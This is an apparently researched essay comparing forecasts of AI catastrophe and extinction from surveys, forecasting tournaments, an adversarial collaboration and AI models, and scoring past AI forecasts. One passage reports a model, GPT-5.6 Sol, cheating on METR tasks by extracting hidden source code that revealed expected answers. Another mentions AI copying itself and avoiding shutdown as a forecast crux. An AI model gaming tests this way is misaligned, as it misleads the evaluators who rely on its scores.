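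The London survey is consistent with the 5% median, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is happening already. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that 68% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Opinions about policy are no easier to convert into probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Some might want that because they put the risk of extinction at 20%, or because they put it at 1% and consider that far too high. Others might be thinking mainly of jobs or cyberattacks.

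### A looser definition of catastrophe

The most alarming recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study that researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland ran with 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates, see how the rest of the group answered, and then revise their own. This one had three rounds, and its experts included professors, government officials, staff of national AI safety institutes and risk managers at large companies. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, assuming no new efforts to reduce the risks.

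An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. LEAP's threshold is much higher, at about 800 million deaths. Hurricane Katrina was costly enough to pass the $100 billion threshold. The top level of MIT FutureTech's published severity scale covers everything from a million deaths to a threat to humanity's existence, so the answers don't show how likely the experts thought extinction was.

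News coverage made the result sound more severe, much as it had with Amodei's 25%. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". But a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody could also have met the study's definition. A University of Queensland (2026) announcement listed the financial and political harms alongside the deaths.

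The looser definition probably explains only part of the gap between this study and LEAP. LEAP's question about smaller events used the same $100 billion threshold and a much lower one for deaths, only 50. Its experts gave such an event at most a one-in-four chance by 2031, from all kinds of AI risk combined. The Delphi experts gave more than 10% to each of 18 kinds. If those were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be more than

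1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The categories aren't independent, since one AI-assisted attack could belong to several of them, so the study implies some lower number. The study also counts harms to democracy and privacy, which LEAP's question left out. The Delphi figures are means, and a few very high answers can pull a mean far above the median, as happened in the AI Impacts survey. Even so, the two groups of experts may disagree, or the Delphi experts may have tended to give every item on a long list a noticeable probability. Lists of ways AI could cause catastrophe can inflate estimates in the same way.

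The experts also considered a world in which companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, five risks stayed above 10% in that case, and all 24 above 5%. The five included inequality, environmental harm, weapons and cyberattacks. These results may help officials decide which problems to work on first, but they provide very little information about human extinction.

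### AI models as forecasters

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Harford described under a slightly different name. It asks four leading AI models for the probability of various disasters and reports the median of their answers. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, from Anthropic. For a global catastrophe caused by AI, they gave higher medians than LEAP's experts at every date:

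| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute updates the forecasts regularly, which may be why Harford's figure for 2050 was below 5%. At launch the models' answers for that year ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median, which is the average of the middle two answers, was 6%, so three of the four models gave between 4.5% and 7.5%, well above Opus 5.

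The models also made conditional forecasts. Each predicted how the best AI system would score on a general index of AI capabilities in March 2027, then assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction. Under this assumption, the forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. In LEAP, the experts' 2030 figure was more than twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, but those scenarios are much further apart than two plausible scores six months from now.

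It is hard to tell whether the models are adding information or repeating what people have written. Their training text includes earlier surveys, arguments about p(doom) and many misquotations. The institute's own launch post misquotes Amodei, attributing to him a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, when he had specified neither extinction nor a date. A model trained on enough such misquotations might give a higher estimate than the evidence supports.

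The models didn't just copy the experts, since their figure for 2050 is three times as high. But a model could get 6% by picking a number between the estimates of a cautious panel and those of alarmed company executives, which would add no new information. Four models also aren't as good as four independent forecasters, because they learned from much of the same text and come from only two companies, so they probably share many of the same errors.

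A better argument for taking AI models' forecasts seriously is that one model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill, so at least some models can do more than repeat opinions. But the test can only score resolved questions, so the models' skill, like that of human superforecasters, may not carry over to distant catastrophes.

AIRO may prove more useful for tracking changes than for its absolute numbers. The institute can ask the models hundreds of questions again whenever something important happens, without the fatigue that human forecasters would feel. If the models' forecasts regularly moved before human forecasts did, and in the right direction judging by resolved questions, they would add information that the human forecasts lacked. But the institute replaces its models as better ones appear, so some shifts in the median will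 reflect a change of model rather than news about the world.

### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can affect forecasts far more than the choice of respondents does. After its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

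In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample the questions in a different format. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give their answers as "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

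| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | no date | 5% |
| 59 people at an existential-risk meeting, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% |
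| 272 Delphi experts, 2025 | over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or similar | 2030 | over 10% for each of 18 risks (means) |
| College graduates, as a percentage | extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 2% |
| College graduates, as "1 in X" | extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 1 in 30 million |

The low answers aren't obviously better than the high ones. At the extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for a typical mammal species, the chance of dying out by 2100 is about 1 in 7,500, roughly 2,000 times higher than 1 in 15 million. Humans are more resilient than most mammals, but they have also built nuclear weapons. Most of the graduates probably had no particular number in mind and were influenced by the format of the question. People usually see percentages in weather reports and election forecasts, where the figures run from about 5% to 95%, and "1 in X" odds in lotteries,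 where the chances are tiny.

Experts might be doing the same thing to a lesser degree. Grace's FAQ addresses the worry that researchers who rarely use probabilities may write "5%" when they mean something like 0.01%. The AI Impacts medians hardly change from one wording of the question to another, and so many people answered exactly 5% that the 45th percentile is the same as the 50th. AI Impacts treats the stability as a sign that the finding is robust, but the medians would probably also be stable if respondents customarily used "5%" to mean that something is unlikely but worth thinking about.

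An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could still be large, since even if experts' answers fell by a factor of only 100, a 5% estimate would become 0.05%.

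Some evidence supports the institute's position. The experts and superforecasters in the tournament were willing to give very small numbers when asked for percentages. Excluding seven who answered zero, the middle 90% of their estimates for extinction caused by AI ran from about one in a million to 37%. LEAP's median expert gave 0.08% for a catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress, an answer nobody who felt confined to whole percentages would give. But a forecaster can use small numbers for the near future and still be influenced by the format when choosing between 5% and 0.5% for 2100.

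The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples people saw first, so it can't show which mattered more. A critic suggested testing them separately, with one group seeing rare events as percentages, such as death by lightning at 0.0003%, and another answering in odds after seeing only common events, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die. If only the first group gave tiny probabilities, the examples would be the cause. The institute could run the same comparison on LEAP's experts, and repeat it any number of times on AIRO's models.

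## Tournaments and structured debate between people who disagree

People who answer a survey don't have to defend their numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together forecasters with very different views and paid them to argue about the risks for four months, but few changed their minds. It ran a smaller and more intensive debate in 2023 to find out why, and the two sides still disagreed widely at the end.

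### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some accounts swap those two numbers, but the superforecasters must be the larger group, because the results summarized by the institute's Rose Hadshar include answers about AI from 88 of them. The experts ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank staff who studied existential risk in general. About 30 of them counted as experts on AI.

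The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's written reasons, and its members could revise their forecasts again. The institute offered money for accuracy and prizes for persuasive reasons. It could check forecasts for dates up to 2030 against events, but for later dates it paid people for predicting what other participants would say.

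By the end, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the chance of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. (A fall in the population to below 5,000 counted as extinction.) It is easy to mistake these totals for estimates about AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), even Karger, the institute's research director, gave the 6% and 1% as figures for AI. The medians for AI alone were lower:

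| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The ratio is smaller for later deadlines, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about when dangerous AI would arrive.

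A survey after the tournament seems to support the same conclusion, but its wording makes it hard to interpret. When the institute told participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. But the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, didn't require AI to be the cause. Without assuming AGI, superforecasters and experts had already given medians of 1% and 6% for extinction from any cause, so the wording could account for the whole increase.

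### AI compared with other risks

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, experts and superforecasters differed most, in percentage points, on AI and least on nuclear war. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about extinction from pathogens. Scott Alexander noticed in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the groups tended to agree where they had past data and to disagree about events without precedent.

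The disagreement over AI looks less exceptional when the forecasts are compared as ratios. The experts' median probability of extinction from nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The nuclear gap looks small in percentage points mainly because both numbers are small.

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, 1% from a natural one, and about 0.01% for extinction from either kind. Their doubts about extinction were often practical. Some pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort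 to kill them. Others on the same teams answered that an AI could use biological weapons, or could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

Despite these differences, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. A superforecaster could, without contradiction, think that nuclear war was a more likely catastrophe than AI but that AI risk was more neglected.

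### Paying people to predict each other

Nobody can pay forecasters today for being right about 2100, so *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Organizers would randomly assign forecasters with excellent records to separate teams and pay each team for predicting the other's median answer. The teams could learn their scores within days.

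Suppose the question is whether an engineered pandemic will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Team A studies the evidence, estimates 4%, and has no reason to think Team B will read the evidence differently, so its best prediction of B's median is also 4%. If B's median turns out to be 5%, A's squared error is (0.04 − 0.05)² = 0.0001. If A had skipped the work and guessed 20%, its squared error would have been 0.0225. A therefore has a reason to work hard and answer honestly.

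Now suppose A finds convincing evidence that the real chance is 15%, but expects B to miss it and answer 5%. A then expects an error of 0.01 if it predicts 15% and none if it predicts 5%, so it does best by leaving the evidence out of its answer. Because the method rewards teams for finding evidence that they expect others to find too, it can favor consensus over truth.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock trace the idea to a thought experiment by the economist John Maynard Keynes. In his imaginary newspaper contest, readers choose the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the reader whose choices come closest to the average wins. A sensible reader ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick. In the same way, if every forecaster expects the others to say 5%, 5% is the winning answer whatever the evidence shows. The researchers knew of this danger and the risk of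 collusion, and designed rules intended to make careful, honest answers the best strategy.

The 2022 tournament used a variation on this, in which participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Someone who believed the probability was 20% could therefore keep that forecast and still earn money by predicting that the superforecasters' median would be about 0.4%. This reduced the pressure to conform, but it gave participants no direct reward for improving their own long-range forecasts.

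Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. The second figure is below the median for all superforecasters and about a twelfth of the median for all AI experts. It comes from only five people, but it shows how widely the experts differed.

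Superforecasters scored better than experts at predicting other people's forecasts. Hadshar thinks this might justify giving more weight to low estimates, if that skill correlates with long-range accuracy. There is some evidence that it correlates with short-range accuracy. But she points out that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

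The link might also arise simply because both medians were low. People often assume that others think as they do. A participant whose own forecast was 20% and who assumed that everyone agreed would misjudge the experts' median by 17 percentage points and the superforecasters' by almost 20. With a forecast of 0.001%, the same assumption would produce errors of 3 points and 0.4 points. Assuming that others agree therefore leads to much larger errors for worried people, even if they are right about AI.

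### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the failure to converge is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views than if they were methodically weighing elusive clues about the future. On this explanation, people seek confirmation more freely when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

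The contrast between short-run and long-run forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks that today's systems are fairly safe but future ones will be deadly should give ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how worried other forecasters are is a real error, since the researchers could check it, but someone who makes that error can still be right about AI.

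Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and then often waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates, who were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had often wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The prizes for persuasion evidently weren't enough to keep everyone engaged. But few of the most active participants changed their minds either, so lack of effort can't be the whole explanation.

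Recruitment probably explains some of the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has long treated AI as a leading danger. A commenter added that joining a months-long tournament about the end of the world is a stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas. This helps explain why the experts began with higher estimates, but not why their estimates stayed high after four months of argument, since people who picked up a belief at a meetup can still consider good objections to it.

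Distrust would explain that better. Karger acknowledges that superforecasters may not know enough about these subjects and that experts may be biased, and each group could have used this as a reason to ignore the other. A superforecaster who believed 0.38% and gave only a tenth of the weight to the experts' 3% would have moved noticeably, to 0.64%. Since neither group moved materially, most participants must have given the other group's opinion less weight than that, or thought they had already allowed for it. Neither group's short-range forecasting justified so much distrust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate overall on short-range questions.

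Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests that they disagreed about something broader than AI, such as how fragile civilization is. The pattern could also come from how people use numbers, since someone reluctant to write anything below 1% will give high estimates for every unlikely risk.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

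When the tournament's results came out in July 2023, Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them amid a dozen other topics. The institute had already run a project relevant to this idea in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical.

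Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All had taken part in the 2022 tournament and had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and held one-on-one video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

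They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, using a narrower definition than usual. It covered only human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below a trillion dollars a year. A permanent AI takeover that left people numerous and prosperous wouldn't count.

| Group | Median at start | Range at start | Median at end | Range at end |
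|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group's median fell by a fifth, but little of that was due to the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that people survive, so their estimate fell even though the future they predicted was not much better. The sixth gave no reason.

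Rosenberg and colleagues see the result as moderate evidence that the two sides had not simply misunderstood each other, since participants could summarize their opponents' arguments well. Karger doubts that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement where 50 to 100 had not. That may be right, but the choice of participants made agreement less likely from the start. The institute had picked the two groups because they disagreed so strongly, and the sceptics had already spent months in the 2022 tournament without coming to share the experts' worry.

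The lack of agreement is also less unusual than it sounds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars asked said such projects had led to some change in their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24% said they had led to none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### The search for cruxes

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger one. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for about an hour's work each. For each of the four, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would believe about existential catastrophe if it happened.

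One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents had forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart, and they could expect the answer to this question to narrow the gap to about 21.5 points, a reduction of only about 5%.

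The sceptics' numbers help to explain why the effect is so small. According to Karger, they gave the event about a 1% chance, and said that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. That would be a tenfold increase. But a person's current estimate has to equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%

This gives *x* ≈ 0.09%. The sceptics therefore thought it 99% likely that the answer to this question would only move them from 0.10% to 0.09%. A question that could change someone's mind can still be a poor crux by this measure, if they think the answer that would change it is unlikely.

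The two sides were also waiting for different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, and one was about whether major powers would go to war, which could set off a race to build more powerful AI. The sceptics were looking for evidence of lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power, since theoretical arguments hadn't persuaded them. Popular topics, such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, were weak cruxes for both. Each group found it highly informative whether its own peers would change their minds. If everyone waits for their peers to do so first, a whole group could keep its view for a long time, although people might also reasonably assume that a peer who had changed their mind had seen important new evidence.

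### Agreement about AI, disagreement about centuries

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

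The typical sceptic expected people to remain in charge for about 350 years after machines had overtaken them at nearly all mental work. Some sceptics argued that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that there would be a long tail of tasks only people could do. The concerned group thought that a much more intelligent system would not stay under human control for long. The two sides started from different reference classes. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived.

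The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy within the next 1,000 years. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute takes this as evidence that the groups disagree largely about timing.

Timing is only part of the explanation, because the 1,000-year question also covered milder outcomes. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the millennium, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, about 19 times their estimate for existential catastrophe by then. They must therefore expect most of the danger to come later, or most of the bad outcomes to fall short of existential catastrophe. Their other answers suggest they expect both. They put the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity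 by 2100 at 1%, eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group put it at 32%, so the two groups still disagreed widely about an outcome that a third of humanity could survive.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups differed mainly in their long-run expectations and broader worldviews, including how far to trust arguments with many theoretical steps. The evidence for different long-run expectations is strong because the participants gave dates and probabilities. "Worldview" is a vaguer explanation because it can cover any disagreement that nothing else explains. The correlation between AI, nuclear and pathogen forecasts in 2022 gives the worldview explanation some independent support.

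The participants showed less sign of disagreeing about values. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Arguments from a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025, came to a similar conclusion without bringing opponents together. It used language models to break down what guests had said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. The models sorted each argument's premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in more than 9,000 pairs, and classified 82% of the pairs as having contradictory conclusions. In those pairs, they looked for root disagreements, meaning ones that would remain even if everything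 else were settled.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Causes | 29% | 40% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |

Two thirds of the root disagreements were thus about causes or future events. In debates about AI companions, speakers also disagreed about what counts as a genuine human relationship.

Speakers often leave their values unstated, so a transcript could make people look more united than they are. The models tried to fill in missing premises, and two human reviewers who checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments had no reservations about 196. That check supports the reconstructions more than the later judgments about where opponents disagree. Most of the paired speakers also never debated each other, and if they had, clarification might have resolved some of the contradictions.

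Koçak and colleagues are fairly hopeful that disagreements over forecasts can shrink as evidence comes in. Their example of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy gives less reason for hope. LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks permanent control is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. Steady progress over the next few years would be some evidence for LeCun's view of the pace. It would be little evidence about whether people could recover, which may be impossible to test without suffering such a failure.

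## Forecasts about AI that can already be scored

Many of the people debating extinction also made forecasts that can now be checked, though nobody can yet tell which side is right about extinction itself. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more.

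### The tournament's first results

The clearest misses were on four tests of AI. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

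| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6% gets 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Four such misses are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because largely the same advances in language models led to all of them.

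Forecasts about climate technology, by contrast, overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

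But individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, always predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

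Neither extending a trend nor assuming no change helps much in forecasting extinction. Extinction has no trend to extend, and assuming no change would always put its probability at zero.

### What a track record can prove

The institute also found no statistically significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so they don't support the sceptical argument that good forecasters aren't worried.

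That may be because the scored questions have little to do with the disagreement. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI will always be harmless and another thinks it will become deadly around 2045. They could give identical answers about hydrogen prices and test scores in 2024 and earn identical scores, however many questions of that kind they were asked. A good record shows that a person weighs evidence carefully, which is a reason to listen to them on most subjects, but it can't show that their extinction estimate is the better one unless it includes questions to which the rival views imply different answers.

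Many of the 38 questions were about things that predictably didn't happen, so they also measure skill only roughly, and a modest link could have gone undetected. The next large batch comes due in 2030. It includes a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. In August and September 2025 the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of them. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and many of them cited a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to a solution. Forecasters who gave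 low probabilities tended to think such problems needed new concepts, which they doubted current AI could produce.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He found the proof with the company's AI, and a computer has checked every step. The announcement came about 14 months after the survey. If the experts' 20% probability were spread evenly over the years to the end of 2030, only about 5% would fall in the first 14 months.

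The forecast hasn't formally resolved, because the question follows the Clay Institute's rules, under which a qualifying outlet must publish the solution, two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must accept it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute does not consider a computer check sufficient and wants people to understand the proof. If a journal published the proof in 2027, the institute could award the prize in 2029 at the earliest. The only prize awarded so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, took more than seven years. A similar delay would make the official answer for 2030 "no", even though AI had done what the panel thought unlikely.

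The experts' 20% for 2030 may therefore have reflected doubts about AI or about the paperwork. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, read the rules closely and gave only 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median expert's 10% for 2027 is hard to reconcile with a two-year wait, which suggests that many of the experts hadn't taken the rules into account. If so, their 20% for 2030 was mostly a judgment about AI, and it was probably too low.

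### Forecasts of task length

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, then estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 50% or 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this "time horizon" describes how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI can work unattended.

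The LEAP panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Horizons were doubling about every four months, so the remaining gap to the experts' median was about two weeks of progress.

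METR updated its measurements on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is probably a 50% horizon, the one METR usually puts first, so it isn't directly comparable with the panel's forecast of the 80% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio held, a 40-hour week would correspond to about seven hours at 80%, twice what the panel expected. The median expert had expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028.

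These numbers have become less reliable as they have grown. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with it counted as success.

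METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Forecasters' biggest known underestimates were about test scores, Olympiad problems and formal proofs, which are all easy to check, and AI improves fastest at that kind of work. Their forecasts may have been less wrong about work that is harder to check.

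### Scoring *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then surpasses people, is unusual among alarming forecasts in giving many numbers and dates. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the authors estimate that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace they had described. Some of the results:

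| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% is an average across categories, used because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%. The speed-up of AI research by AI, which drives the whole plot, was well behind schedule in 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent review, was more favorable about computer use and found that a model had come within three percentage points of the predicted score a month after the forecast date.

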